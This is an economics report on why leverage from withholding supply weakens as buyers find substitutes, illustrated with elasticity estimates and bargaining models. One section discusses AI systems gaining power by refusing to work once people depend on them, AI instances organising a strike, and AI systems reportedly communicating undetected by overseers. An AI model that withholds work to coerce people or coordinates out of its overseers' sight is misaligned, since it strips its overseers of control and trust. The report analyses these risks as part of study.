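# Why leverage from withholding supply fades as buyers find substitutes

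## What is leverage from withholding supply?

Withholding supply means deliberately cutting or stopping it to obtain something from those who depend on it. Workers withhold their labour when they strike, and governments withhold goods when they ban exports of oil or grain to a country whose policy they want to change. The target is the buyer, firm or government from which the withholder wants something, and the concession is what the target gives up to have the supply restored. A failed harvest or a burst pipeline also leaves buyers short, but it is not withholding because nobody is asking them for anything. Such accidents are still useful evidence because buyers adapt to them in much the same way as they adapt to withholding.

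### A town with one bakery

Suppose a town has one bakery, in a shop that the baker rents from the town council. He closes it and tells the council that he will bake again once it pays €1,500 towards a new oven. The baker is the withholder, the council is the target, and the €1,500 is the concession he wants. The households that go without bread are not the target, and their hardship gives the baker power over the council only to the extent that the council cares about it.

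For the first few days, many households eat bread from the freezer. This bread is a buffer, meaning stocks, spare capacity or reserves that cover a shortage for a time without people changing how they do things. A buffer works at once but runs out, and when the freezers are empty, people turn to a fallback, the alternative a buyer uses when supply stops. Some drive to the next town, some bake at home, and the grocer looks for a wholesaler who will deliver. A fallback is often slow and clumsy at first but gets better with use.

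Economists measure how readily buyers cut back by the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. (Strictly speaking, it is negative, but this report omits the minus sign.) If the price of bread rises by 10 per cent and people buy 2 per cent less, the elasticity is 0.2. When elasticity is low, people would pay a great deal to avoid losing a few loaves, so a shortage hurts them badly.

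Elasticity depends on how long people have had to respond. In the short run, their equipment, contracts and skills are the same as when the bakery closed. In the long run, households can buy bread machines, the grocer can sign with a bakery elsewhere, and somebody can open a new bakery. The same 10 per cent rise in price might then cut purchases by 8 per cent, an elasticity of 0.8. These numbers are invented, but elasticity usually rises over time because most alternatives take time to set up.

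For a firm that uses bread to make something else, the useful measure is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily the firm can replace one input with another when their relative price changes. Say the town's café makes sandwiches from the baker's bread and from wraps that it buys elsewhere. If bread becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to wraps and the café's ratio of bread to wraps falls by half a per cent, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. In the formula that economists most often use for production, the café can keep making sandwiches without bread only if the elasticity is above one. Otherwise, its output falls to nothing, however many wraps it has.

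### Weekly loss, remaining loss and leverage

People use "the damage from a cut-off" to mean at least three different amounts, and only one of them shows whether the council should pay.

Suppose the town loses €1,000 in the first week through extra driving, more expensive bread and meals that people like less. As people adapt, the loss falls by €200 each week, reaching zero in the sixth week. Suppose also that the baker needs a week to restart after he gets his money, because he has to order flour and call back his staff, and that the council counts every euro of the town's loss as its own.

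| When the council decides | Loss in the coming week | Total loss still to come | Leverage: loss that conceding avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first day | €1,000 | €3,000 | €2,000 |
| After one week | €800 | €2,000 | €1,200 |
| After two weeks | €600 | €1,200 | €600 |
| After three weeks | €400 | €600 | €200 |
| After four weeks | €200 | €200 | €0 |

Leverage is the loss that the target can still avoid by conceding. On the first day it is €2,000, so paying €1,500 is cheaper. A week later it is €1,200, so the council is better off refusing, even though the town has already lost €1,000 and is still losing €800 a week. The €1,000 doesn't affect the choice because no deal can recover it.

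The gap between the last two columns comes entirely from the week that the baker needs to restart. The gap would be much wider if the oven had burned down, because the town would lose just as much each week and a payment would avoid none of that loss until the oven was replaced. The gap also widens if the council expects the baker to run short of money and reopen anyway. If he were sure to give up after two weeks, the loss to come, as measured on the first day, would be €1,800. Conceding would avoid only €800 of that, so the council should refuse from the start. A concession is also worth less if the baker can close again next month and ask for more.

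Suppose instead that the loss never reaches zero, because bread from the next town will always cost the town €100 a week more. That is a tenth of the first week's €1,000 loss, but it adds up to €5,200 a year, more than the total loss in the table. A council that looked a few years ahead would then have good reason to pay even after everyone had adapted. So leverage can last even when the weekly loss falls, depending largely on where the loss settles and how far ahead the target looks.

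### What each side gets without a deal

Leverage sets the most that a sensible target would give up. Bargaining theory, the part of economics that studies how two parties divide the gains from an agreement, deals with how much of that the withholder actually obtains. Its central idea is the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they make no deal. In the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, the parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains, each measured from that party's disagreement point.

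The baker would also lose profit by staying shut, say €800 no matter when the two sides talk. If the council pays him an amount *t* on the first day, the council gains 2,000 − *t* compared with no deal and the baker gains 800 + *t*. The product (2,000 − *t*)(800 + *t*) is largest when *t* is 600, which leaves each side €1,400 better off. After one week the council's avoidable loss has fallen to €1,200, and the same calculation gives a payment of €200. After two weeks it gives minus €100, which means the baker would have to pay the council €100 to be let back in. His threat has not changed, but he has lost his advantage because the council would now lose less without him.

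Real negotiators do not have to split the gains this way. A later version of Nash's solution, by the economist Ehud Kalai, gives more weight to the gains of the side with more bargaining power. That power can represent patience or the ability to commit to a position. A patient baker could therefore get more than €600 on the first day, but not more than €2,000.

The parties can also change their disagreement points. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) stresses, following Nash (1953), that the disagreement point reflects what each party can do to the other as well as what each would have alone. Mohseni therefore distinguishes it from the no-interaction baseline, which is how each party would fare in the absence of the other. The two differ in the bakery town. Before there was a bakery, every household had an oven and knew how to use it. Then people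 threw out the ovens and forgot the recipes. When the baker closes, they are worse off than if he had never come, and much of their adapting is recovering what they once had. An outsider who estimated the baker's power from how the town lived before him would underestimate it in the first weeks after he closes.

Economists who study trade disputes use the same idea, often calling it a "threat point". *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models trade coercion as bargaining in which a country can threaten its rival with a trade crisis. The outcome depends on the political pressure that shortages and lost export markets would create during the crisis. Lost export markets correspond to the baker's €800, because a seller who stops selling gives up income. The model also assumes that the defender has an advantage that grows with the strength of an informal norm against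 yielding to coercion. This assumption is reasonable, because a council may refuse a payment it could easily afford so that the butcher doesn't try the same thing.

### Hirschman's account of trade and power

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of this kind of leverage between states. Hirschman had in mind Nazi Germany's trade with the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. He distinguished two ways in which trade adds to a state's power. Imports make the state richer and better armed, which he called the supply effect. Other countries also come to depend on trade that the state can interrupt, which he called the influence effect. The state need not interrupt the trade, since its partners know that it could and may shape their policies accordingly.

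Hirschman argued that the strength of this influence depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, since that is what it would lose if the trade stopped. It also depends on how long and painful the partner's search for other suppliers and markets would be. A state that wanted influence would therefore seek partners for whom the trade was large and switching was hard. It might buy their crops at prices nobody else would match, so that their farmers had nowhere else to sell. The same trade could be vital to a small country and minor to Germany, and the influence came from that difference.

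The book had almost no readers at first. *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* reports that it received one brief summary in the *American Political Science Review* and that other economists rarely if ever cited it. The book has since become a founding text of geoeconomics, the study of how states use economic ties for strategic ends.

*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) tests the central idea of Hirschman's argument. It uses a model of trade and sanctions to measure power between pairs of countries, then compares the results with their trade balances. Removing the imbalance between two countries from the trade data hardly changed which of them had more power. Across a wide range of regressions, including the trade balance raised the share of the variation in power explained by a median of one thousandth. The test covers only part of Hirschman's argument because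 it calculates a country's ability to harm the other more than itself, not whether governments give way. The results do count against the common belief that a trade surplus, or a deficit, necessarily gives a country more power.

In Hirschman's account, a supplier's power depends on how hard and slow it is for the partner to switch. If so, a supplier who carries out the threat prompts the partner to start switching, and so begins to lose that power. The claim to be tested is therefore that withholding supply hurts buyers most early on, and that the effect weakens as they conserve, reroute, retool and find other suppliers.

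The claim that leverage fades could fail in several ways. Large stocks could delay the worst of the loss for months. Some damage builds up over time, as when firms that could have survived one month without an input go bankrupt in the third. The withholder may block the fallbacks, or no tolerable fallback may exist. Even where leverage erodes, the withholder wins if the target gives in first, so how quickly targets adapt matters only in comparison with how quickly they concede.

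### Why the claim matters for AI

An economy could come to rely on AI systems as the town relies on its baker. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described a gradual route to AI dominance in which AI's growing share of the economy strengthens the incentive to develop more of it and to hand over control. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also says that an AI system seeking power against its developers' wishes might rely heavily on peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. Once people depended on those goods and services, the system might gain power just by refusing to work.

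Most discussion of dependence between people and AI concerns the leverage humans have over AI. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Mohseni quotes, argued in 2022 that people who remain indispensable keep their bargaining power. Mohseni's model shows what this requires. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if humans receive at least the share that sustains their labour, institutions and infrastructure. If they receive less, its productivity drops to a fraction θ, which measures its independence from them. An AI that cares nothing for humans can take everything and produce θ, or leave humans the share they need, *x*, and produce 1 − *x*. It prefers to leave them that share only while θ is less than 1 − *x*. If humans need a fifth of all resources both to keep working and to be as well off as they were before AI, exchange can protect them until the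 AI is 80 per cent as productive without them.

That condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability. An AI that produces a thousand times as much per unit of resources still needs humans if θ is low. Applied to people's dependence on AI, the same reasoning suggests that an AI system's leverage over an economy would depend less on how much it produced than on how well people could manage without it. Mohseni treats independence as changing over the course of AI development. In a cut-off, people's independence from the AI would change week by week as firms brought in other systems or put people back to work.

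How long such power would last is in dispute. In the blog post *should you honor an ais picket line* (June 2026), Bayesian Investor argues that AI systems would find leverage harder to build than human employees do, even if their work mattered as much. The company could restore an earlier copy from backup, and the strikers would have to win over each restored copy or rely on human help, for instance by persuading well-known bloggers to call for a boycott. Bayesian Investor also argued that AI instances had few means of reaching one another, but later withdrew that part after learning that a significant number of OpenAI's AI systems had already been communicating undetected for a month when the post appeared.

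The correction also weakens the argument from backups, because strikers could use a channel between instances to recruit the restored copies. It doesn't settle how quickly customers could find substitutes. No AI system is known to have cut off an economy that relied on it, so the evidence has to come mostly from cases where buyers suddenly lost access to oil, gas or other goods.

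## Why do buyers adapt more the longer a shortage lasts, and how fast?

A haulage company that runs short of diesel can cancel its least profitable trips the same afternoon, but it may need years to replace its lorries with electric ones. Several other responses take longer than cancelling trips but less time than replacing lorries, and each is delayed for a different reason. The company adapts more as the shortage continues mainly because more of these responses become possible.

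### What a buyer can do, and when

The company first does without some trips, since it only has to notice the shortage and decide which ones to drop. It soon runs out of trips it can easily spare. EnterpriseAM's *Refined fuels are where the hit lands*, which relays an analysis by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, describes this pattern in the 2026 oil shortage. High prices mostly reduced discretionary use such as air travel, while freight, farming and construction had few near-term substitutes for diesel.

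The company can also save fuel with its existing lorries by driving them more slowly or waiting until each one is full. This requires little more than new schedules, but the lorries themselves limit the savings. Driving more slowly also means the company makes fewer deliveries, just as shipping firms that reduce speed to save fuel carry less cargo in a year with the same ships.

Switching to another supplier takes longer. The company has to find a depot with diesel to spare, agree a price and wait for delivery. If the goods come by sea, the voyage alone can take weeks. After the Strait of Hormuz closed at the end of February 2026, US crude exports by sea did not pick up until April, when they were 38 per cent higher than in March. Kilian and Patel (2026), in *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil*, attribute the delay to the time it took to redirect tankers.

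Existing contracts can delay buyers' switch to substitutes for years. Deryugina, MacKay and Reif (2020), in *The Long-Run Dynamics of Electricity Demand*, describe how a shale gas boom allowed new suppliers in Illinois to offer cheaper electricity while the state's largest utility, ComEd, still had to buy at a high price under a long-term contract. Contracts can also postpone the pressure to adapt. An airline that fixed its fuel price by contract before a shortage has little reason to save fuel until the contract ends.

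A manufacturer may be able to redesign its product to need less of the scarce input, but it then has to test the new version and sometimes get approval from customers or regulators. Replacing equipment usually takes longer, because the old machines have years of use left and the makers of new ones may have waiting lists. New equipment can also require new skills. A mechanic who has only worked on diesel engines has to learn about high-voltage batteries, and the garage can't speed this up much by paying more. Inventing a new substitute has the least predictable delay, because nobody knows in advance whether it will work.

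These responses overlap, and the company could start several of them on the first day. Whether it does depends on how long it expects the shortage to last. If it expects diesel to be back next month, it will cancel trips but won't order lorries, and it could go on expecting that month after month for a year.

### The Le Chatelier principle

The chemist Henri Le Chatelier proposed in the 1880s that a system in equilibrium responds to a disturbance by partly offsetting it. The economist Paul Samuelson brought the idea into economics in 1947. In *An Extension of the Lechatelier Principle*, Samuelson (1960) called the original principle vague and often teleological, and treated it as a precise theorem about anyone maximizing something. For a buyer, the theorem means that when a fixed input becomes adjustable, the buyer's response to a price change grows or stays the same.

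A laundry provides a small example. It buys *x* cylinders of gas a week and keeps *k* gas dryers, and its weekly profit in euros is

120*x* − 10*x*² + 10*xk* − 5*k*² − *px*

where *p* is the price of a cylinder. The term 10*xk* makes gas more valuable to the laundry when it has more dryers, and 5*k*² is the cost of keeping them. At €40 a cylinder, the laundry does best with eight cylinders and eight dryers. The price then rises to €60.

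| | Cylinders a week | Dryers | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price rise | 8 | 8 | €320 |
| After it, with no response | 8 | 8 | €160 |
| Short run, with the number of dryers fixed | 7 | 8 | €170 |
| Long run, with everything free to change | 6 | 6 | €180 |

In the short run the laundry can only cut back on gas, and it buys one cylinder fewer. In the long run it also gets rid of two dryers. Gas is worth less to it with fewer dryers, so it gives up another cylinder. A price rise of 50 per cent reduces its purchases by 12.5 per cent at first and by 25 per cent in the end, so the elasticity doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. Similarly, if the laundry could install a heat pump, expensive gas would lead it to do so, and the pump would reduce its need for gas.

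By the same reasoning, government rationing, which Samuelson's paper mentions, lowers the price elasticity of demand because it limits what buyers can do. If the state limited the laundry's electricity, the laundry could not replace gas dryers with electric ones, however expensive gas became.

In this example the buyer can't change the number of dryers at first but can change it later at no cost. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts made the same assumption in their 1996 version of the principle, in which some inputs are fixed in the short run and the rest can change at no cost. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, show that the principle holds under much looser assumptions. Adjustment costs can take almost any form, as long as a smaller change never costs more than a larger one in the same direction. The buyer's choices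 also have to reinforce one another, as using less gas and keeping fewer dryers do.

Dekel and colleagues also show that, under some additional assumptions, a buyer who plans ahead and faces a lasting change moves towards the long-run choice without turning back. Buyers who care only about the present move in the same direction, but may move more slowly. A company whose managers expect to leave within a year could therefore be slow to adapt even when it has the money and the equipment is for sale. These results don't determine how many months the adjustment takes, which depends on how steeply costs rise with the size of each change.

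The principle can fail when the price change is large, as Samuelson recognised. For example, a workshop might sell €90 of glass a week using an old furnace that burns two cylinders of gas a week. A new furnace would burn only one, but leasing it would cost €30 a week and take a year to arrange. At €20 a cylinder, the workshop prefers the old furnace, which costs €40 a week against €50 for the new one. If gas goes up to €50 a cylinder, the old furnace would burn €100 of gas a week, so the workshop closes and buys none. A year later it leases the new furnace, reopens with costs of €80 a week and buys one cylinder a week.

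The workshop's purchases fall from two cylinders to none and then recover to one, so it responds more in the short run than in the long run. This happens because the new furnace is a substitute for gas at the low price and a complement to it at the high price. With gas at €20, the furnace would halve the workshop's purchases, but with gas at €50, it lets the closed workshop start buying again.

Compared with its original profit, the workshop's loss still falls as expected, from €50 a week while it is closed to €40 a week after it reopens. A new option can't leave the workshop worse off, because the workshop could turn it down. This fits the claim that leverage fades, since leverage depends on the buyer's loss and not on how much gas it buys. But the argument fails if old options disappear while the workshop waits for new ones. If the glassblowers find other jobs during the year, the workshop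 may be unable to reopen.

### Equipment that fixes how much a buyer needs

Before buying a machine, a company can often choose how much energy the machine will use. Afterwards, the company can usually do little to cut that energy use except run the machine less. Economists call such equipment "putty-clay" because its design can be shaped like putty before it is built but is fixed like baked clay afterwards.

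Suppose the haulage company's lorries burn 30 litres of diesel per 100 kilometres and new ones would burn 24. If lorries last ten years and the company replaces a tenth of them each year, the fleet's consumption falls by only 2 per cent of its original level each year. After five years the company has made half of the eventual 20 per cent saving.

The company could scrap its old lorries early, but it has already paid for those and would have to buy the new ones. If buying a new lorry adds €20 to the cost of every 100 kilometres, saving six litres of diesel over that distance covers this only when diesel costs more than €3.33 a litre. The company therefore waits for its lorries to wear out unless diesel rises above that price. If it does, the company would like to replace the whole fleet at once, and the delay then depends on how fast manufacturers can build lorries.

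Energy use in a country changes little in the years after energy prices change, yet it differs a good deal between countries whose prices have differed for a long time. Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, in *Models of Energy Use* (1999), explained both facts with putty-clay equipment, meaning machines whose energy use is fixed once a firm buys them. In this model, energy use changes little at first because firms keep running the machines they already own, and it differs between countries because firms facing different prices chose to buy different machines.

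### How quickly buyers have responded

The clearest evidence on timing comes from household electricity in Illinois. From 2010, many towns held referendums on whether to choose a new electricity supplier for their residents. If a town switched, its residents were switched automatically unless they opted out. The same utility still billed them, so almost nothing changed except the price. Deryugina and colleagues compared each town that switched with five that had not approved a switch and had similar monthly electricity use in 2008 and 2009.

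By the end of the first year after a referendum, the price had fallen by 24 per cent and use had risen by 6.1 per cent, relative to the comparison towns. The elasticity was 0.09 in the first six months and 0.27 after 25 to 30 months. Deryugina and colleagues used a model to extend the trend and forecast an elasticity of 0.35 after about ten years. If that forecast is right, households made roughly a quarter of their eventual response in the first six months and about three quarters within two and a half years.

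The price fell in this case, so the households were adjusting by using more electricity, and cutting back may take a different amount of time. A family can buy a second freezer whenever electricity gets cheaper, but it may keep an inefficient old one until it breaks, even if electricity becomes expensive.

Responses to a price change do not always grow over time. Deryugina and colleagues cite a study in which borrowers' sensitivity to interest rates rose from 1.1 in the first year to 2.9 in the third, but also one in which an appliance rebate programme had much the same effect after three years as after one. One likely explanation for the rebate result is that people replace an appliance straight away, which leaves little for them to do later.

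*A meta-analysis on the price elasticity of energy demand* (Labandeira, Labeaga and López-Otero, 2016) combined results from 416 papers produced between 1990 and 2014. Adjusted for differences in method, the average elasticity for energy in general was 0.22 in the short term and 0.65 in the long term. For natural gas, the values were 0.22 and 0.85, and for diesel they were 0.20 and 0.60. The meta-analysis is less useful for timing because it doesn't specify how many months either term covers.

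The averages may also be too high. Chance produces some estimates in which a price rise appears to increase demand. Economists rarely publish these, but they do publish estimates that are too large in the expected direction. Labandeira and colleagues report an earlier meta-analysis of gasoline demand, by Havranek and colleagues, that corrected for this selection and put the elasticity at 0.09 in the short term and 0.31 in the long term. Both values are less than half those that Labandeira and colleagues give for gasoline, but the long-term value is still more than three times the short-term one.

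Another of their results suggests that buyers may have fewer ways to respond to a second shortage. Long-term elasticities were lower in data from after the 1973 oil crisis, probably because the crisis had already led people to make the easier savings. They needed less energy than before, so adapting to the first shortage did not necessarily leave them more exposed, but what they still needed was harder to give up.

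Energy studies mostly measure how far people reduce their use of a fuel, including by switching to other fuels. The best evidence on how fast buyers change suppliers comes from tariffs, which are taxes on imports. World Trade Organization rules require a country to charge all members the same tariff, except those with which it has a preferential agreement. A change aimed at one large exporter therefore also affects small exporters that did nothing to prompt it. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) compares sales by those small exporters with sales by countries whose preferential tariffs had not changed, using data on 183 economies and more than 5,000 types of product between 1995 and 2018.

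When a tariff added 1 per cent to the cost of an exporter's goods, the value of its sales fell by 0.76 per cent in the following year and by about 2 per cent after seven to ten years, when the estimates levelled off. The method holds constant each country's total demand for a product, so the result reflects buyers switching between sources rather than consumers giving up the product. New sellers may cause part of the delay, since Boehm and colleagues infer that exporters' costs rise steeply when they try to expand quickly.

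A long-run value of 2 is lower than the 3 to 7 that conventional methods give and the 5 that many trade models assume. Boehm and colleagues argue that the conventional estimates partly reflect old ties between countries rather than responses to tariffs. For instance, a country that has always liked another's wine may both import a lot of it and set a low tariff on it. If Boehm and colleagues are right, imports are harder to replace than most trade models assume, and a supplier would have more leverage than those models predict even after its buyers had adapted as far as they could. They calculate that the gains from trade, which are what a country would lose without it, are five to six times as large as an elasticity of 5 would imply.

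In these studies, the long-run response is about 2.5 to 4 times as large as the early one. Its absolute size varies far more, and so does the time buyers take to reach it.

### The first weeks and months

Six months can be a long time in a supply dispute, but there is less evidence on the first few weeks. It shows buyers responding less than the short-run averages above suggest. EnterpriseAM reports that Oxford Economics put the short-run elasticity of oil demand at about 0.03 in 2026. At that elasticity, a 79 per cent rise in the price of crude would reduce world demand by only about 2.4 million barrels a day, when supply was short by around 10 million. This is a forecaster's working figure and deserves less weight than the Illinois estimates, but it is plausible for a period when few people can change anything except how much they travel.

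Firms that depend on particular parts can find it even harder to substitute. In March 2011 the Tōhoku earthquake and tsunami stopped production at many Japanese factories, and companies abroad suddenly lost parts they relied on. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, found that output at US affiliates of Japanese companies fell roughly one for one with imports in the following months. That implies an elasticity of substitution close to zero, meaning that the firms could barely replace the missing imports with other inputs.

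These affiliates relied on Japanese inputs more than almost any other firms in America, so they are an extreme case. They also had reason to expect their parent companies to resume deliveries. Redesigning a car to use another gearbox makes little sense if the usual one will be back before the new design is ready. So although the earthquake shows how little such firms could do in a few months, we can't infer from it how much they would have done if the parts had never come back.

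Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (2016), found that the problem extends beyond such closely tied firms. When natural disasters hit the suppliers of American companies, the companies lost sales too, especially if the supplier made a specialised input that few others could provide. A withholder's early leverage over a firm may therefore depend more on how specialised the input is than on how much the firm spends on it.

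### Rival suppliers have delays of their own

A haulage company that loses its diesel supplier may be able to buy from another depot within days. If every haulage company loses its supplier, they can't all do that unless somebody produces more diesel. Buyers as a group can therefore switch only as fast as rival suppliers can expand.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz was a severe test of how quickly oil producers elsewhere could respond to a shortage. Shale oil producers in the United States had a reputation for reacting quickly. Two studies had estimated that when the price rose by 1 per cent, they increased output by 0.6 per cent or more within a month, a supply elasticity of at least 0.6. Kilian and Patel checked those estimates against what producers did. In March 2026 the US oil price was about 42 per cent higher than in February, and shale output rose by 0.75 per cent. From March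 to May the price was about 61 per cent above its average for the previous three months, and output was up by 1.2 per cent. Both comparisons give an elasticity of 0.02, effectively zero.

A single episode can't provide a margin of error, but the result is credible because of how long it takes to open a well. Kilian and Patel examined 21,299 wells that producers completed in 2023 and 2024. The median time from the arrival of a drilling rig to the first oil was 5.7 months, and finding a rig and getting it to the site usually takes another month or two. Wells that were already drilled but not finished were faster, with a median of 1.4 months from the arrival of a completion crew. But the country had only 2,357 such wells in February 2026, and producers would have had to finish more than 12,000 in March to match an elasticity of 0.62.

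Producers also had little incentive to start drilling. At the end of March, traders were pricing oil for delivery in 2027 close to its pre-war level of $67 a barrel, which suggests that they expected the shortage to end by then. A new shale well has to earn most of its money early, because its output falls to a fifth of the peak in less than two years. A producer who took seven months to open a well could therefore miss the high prices. In the first month, the time needed to open wells would have been enough to keep extra output close to zero. Over a longer period, expectations also matter, because rivals will build less if they think the withholder is about to give up or make a deal.

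### What the estimates leave open about a sudden cut-off

The values below measure different kinds of response, so readers can compare the short run with the long run within a row, but generally not the size of the numbers across rows.

| Response | Short-run value | Long-run value | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy demand, average of many studies (Labandeira and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.65 | Not given in months or years |
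| Household electricity in Illinois (Deryugina and colleagues) | 0.09 in the first six months | 0.27 after 25–30 months; forecast of 0.35 | About two years to reach 0.27, about ten to reach 0.35 |
| Imports from one country after a tariff change (Boehm and colleagues) | 0.76 after a year | About 2 | Seven to ten years |
| Substitution for Japanese parts after the earthquake (Boehm and colleagues) | Close to 0 in the first months | Not estimated | Not estimated |
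| World oil demand in 2026 (Oxford Economics, in EnterpriseAM) | About 0.03 | Not given | Not given |
| US shale oil supply in 2026 (Kilian and Patel) | 0.02 after one month and after one quarter | Not estimated | About seven months before a new well produces |

Most of the long-run elasticities come from price changes that left buyers with plenty to buy. A cut-off can remove most of the supply at once, and an elasticity measured near the normal price predicts poorly what happens then. Suppose buyers suddenly lose 80 per cent of an input with an elasticity of 0.2. If demand follows a straight line, so that each extra euro on the price reduces purchases by the same amount, the price has to rise to five times its old level to reduce demand to what is left. If the elasticity instead stays at 0.2 however high the price goes, the price has to rise to 3,125 times its old level. A price rise of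 10 per cent could hardly distinguish between these two cases, because which is closer to the truth depends on what people use the last fifth of the supply for.

Buyers could also adjust more slowly or more quickly than Boehm and colleagues found. That study measured how buyers responded when small exporters became more expensive, and those buyers had only modest quantities to replace. When a dominant supplier stops selling, all its customers look for substitutes at once, and they may have to wait for somebody to build new capacity. But a crisis can make it worth scrapping equipment that would otherwise have run for years, and governments can remove obstacles, as Germany did in 2022 when it sped up permits for terminals to import gas by ship.

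Buyers' expectations also differ. The Illinois towns typically signed contracts for one to three years, so households could count on the new price for a while. During a cut-off, supply might resume next week, so buyers with stocks can wait. A shortage that always seems about to end could last for months without prompting much investment in alternatives.

Finally, an elasticity measures how much less people buy but doesn't show how much buying less hurts them. The glass workshop that closed when gas reached €50 would count as highly responsive because it stopped buying gas, but so would a workshop that had switched to an electric furnace and lost almost nothing. To work out how much leverage the gas supplier has left, one would need to know whether its customers had closed or switched.

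## How does rising elasticity reduce leverage?

When a supplier withholds part of the supply of a good, buyers compete for the rest, and the price rises until they want only as much as is available. The less readily buyers cut back, the more the price rises. Estimating what a shortage costs them therefore requires both the size of the cut and the elasticity of demand.

### Withholding part of the supply

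Suppose that demand follows a straight line, with a price elasticity of ε at the original price. If a supplier withholds a share *q* of the total and nobody else produces more, the price rises by

*q*/ε

as a share of the original price. Withholding 10 per cent at an elasticity of 0.1 therefore doubles the price.

Buyers now pay *q*/ε more for each unit they still get, and those units make up 1 − *q* of the original quantity. They also go without the share *q*, which was worth more to them than it used to cost. The first unit they give up was worth hardly more than the old price and the last was worth almost the new one, so on average they lose half the price rise on each. The total loss, as a share of their original spending, is

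(1 − *q*) × *q*/ε + ½*q* × *q*/ε = (1 − *q*/2) × *q*/ε

With a 10 per cent cut and an elasticity of 0.1, this is 90 plus 5, or 95 per cent. The formula counts only what buyers lose. If a glass workshop closes because gas is too expensive, the sum includes the owner's lost profit but not the lost wages of glassblowers who can't find other work.

In this example, the elasticity rises from 0.1 towards 0.5, with half of the remaining gap closing every six months. These numbers are invented, and the fivefold increase is a little larger than most studies find.

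| Time since the cut | Elasticity | Price rise | Buyers' loss as a share of original spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.1 | 100% | 95% |
| Six months | 0.3 | 33% | 32% |
| Twelve months | 0.4 | 25% | 24% |
| In the end | 0.5 | 20% | 19% |

The weekly loss from a continued cut-off falls faster than the elasticity rises. The loss is divided by the elasticity, so it halves when the elasticity goes from 0.1 to 0.2, which takes only about two and a half months. This halving time, called the adjustment half-life, gets longer as the shortage goes on. The loss halves again when the elasticity reaches 0.4, which takes another nine and a half months, and it never halves a third time.

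Most of the buyers' loss goes to the remaining sellers. Of the initial 95 per cent loss, 90 points are extra money paid for the same goods. If those sellers are in the target's own country, the government can tax them and compensate the buyers, leaving the country as a whole only 5 per cent worse off. If they are abroad, the country loses the full 95 per cent. A supplier may therefore have much less leverage over a country that produces most of its own oil than over one that imports it all, even if motorists in both pay the same price.

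Rising elasticity can also make withholding more expensive for the supplier. Suppose a supplier that sold 40 of every 100 units at €1 each withholds 10 of them. At first it sells the remaining 30 at €2 each and earns €60 instead of €40. As buyers find substitutes, its revenue falls back to €40 after six months and eventually to €36. Ignoring what it saves by producing less, the supplier can pressure buyers at a profit for six months, but continuing after that costs it money.

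If rival suppliers raise output by η per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the price, the formula for the price increase becomes *q*/(ε + (1 − *q*)η). Kilian and Patel found an η of 0.02 for American shale producers. At that value, a 10 per cent cut still raises the price by 85 per cent when the elasticity of demand is 0.1. If η were 0.5, the price would rise by only 18 per cent.

### How much the path depends on the model

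The table comes from putting a schedule of elasticities into a formula that doesn't include time, not from modeling how buyers decide each month how much to adapt. A six-month elasticity normally describes buyers who have faced the same higher price for all six months. In the table, the price falls over those months from double its original level to a third above it, so buyers have less reason to keep adapting.

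The partial-adjustment model, a standard way to estimate short-run and long-run elasticities, produces a very different path. In this model, the current price determines how much buyers would eventually like to buy, and each period they close a fixed fraction of the gap between that amount and what they bought the period before. If the long-run elasticity is 0.5 and buyers close a fifth of the gap each period, the short-run elasticity is 0.1.

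Suppose the supplier again withholds 10 per cent. Because buyers close only a fifth of the gap each period, they will cut their purchases by 10 per cent in the first period only if they eventually want to cut them by 50 per cent, which takes a price rise of 100 per cent. In the second period they start from the lower quantity, and a price 20 per cent above its original level is enough to keep them there. The price therefore reaches its long-run level after one period and stays there. Putting this model's elasticities into the simple formula would instead give price rises of 100, 56 and 41 per cent in the first three periods.

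Such a sudden fall is implausible when buyers' needs depend on their equipment. The partial-adjustment model treats all reductions alike, so it counts a haulage company that has cancelled a tenth of its trips as having adapted as much as one that has bought more efficient lorries. But the cancelled trips may be just as valuable in the second month as in the first, and the company will keep bidding for diesel until it finds a better way to save fuel. If that means buying new lorries, the high price could persist for years. The path in the table lies between these extremes and is a reasonable sketch of a loss that falls quickly and then slowly, but other assumptions would give different percentages.

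The buyers' loss also depends on the shape of the demand curve, mainly at the start. If the curve has constant elasticity instead of being a straight line, the 10 per cent cut initially raises the price by 187 per cent, and the loss is 176 per cent of buyers' original spending, nearly twice the figure in the table. Once the elasticity has reached 0.5, the loss is 22 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the straight line. The estimate of leverage is therefore least certain in the first weeks, when leverage is likely to be greatest.

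### Losing an input altogether

After a complete cut-off there is nothing left for buyers to bid for, and the loss depends on what they can make from other inputs. Economists usually calculate it with a production formula in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, is the same whatever the mix of inputs. The cost of making one unit of output is then a sum of one term per input, raised to the power 1/(1 − σ), and each input's term is as large a part of the sum as that input is of total spending. Removing an input with spending share *s* leaves 1 − *s* of the sum. If the other inputs cost the same as before and the firm spends the same amount in total, its output falls by

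1 − (1 − *s*)^(1/(σ − 1))

Withholding an input that accounts for 5 per cent of spending causes a loss of 22.6 per cent when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1.2, 5 per cent when it is 2 and 1.3 per cent when it is 5. The loss equals the spending share only when σ is 2. When σ is 5, suppliers would have to withhold inputs that account for 64 per cent of spending to cause a 22.6 per cent loss.

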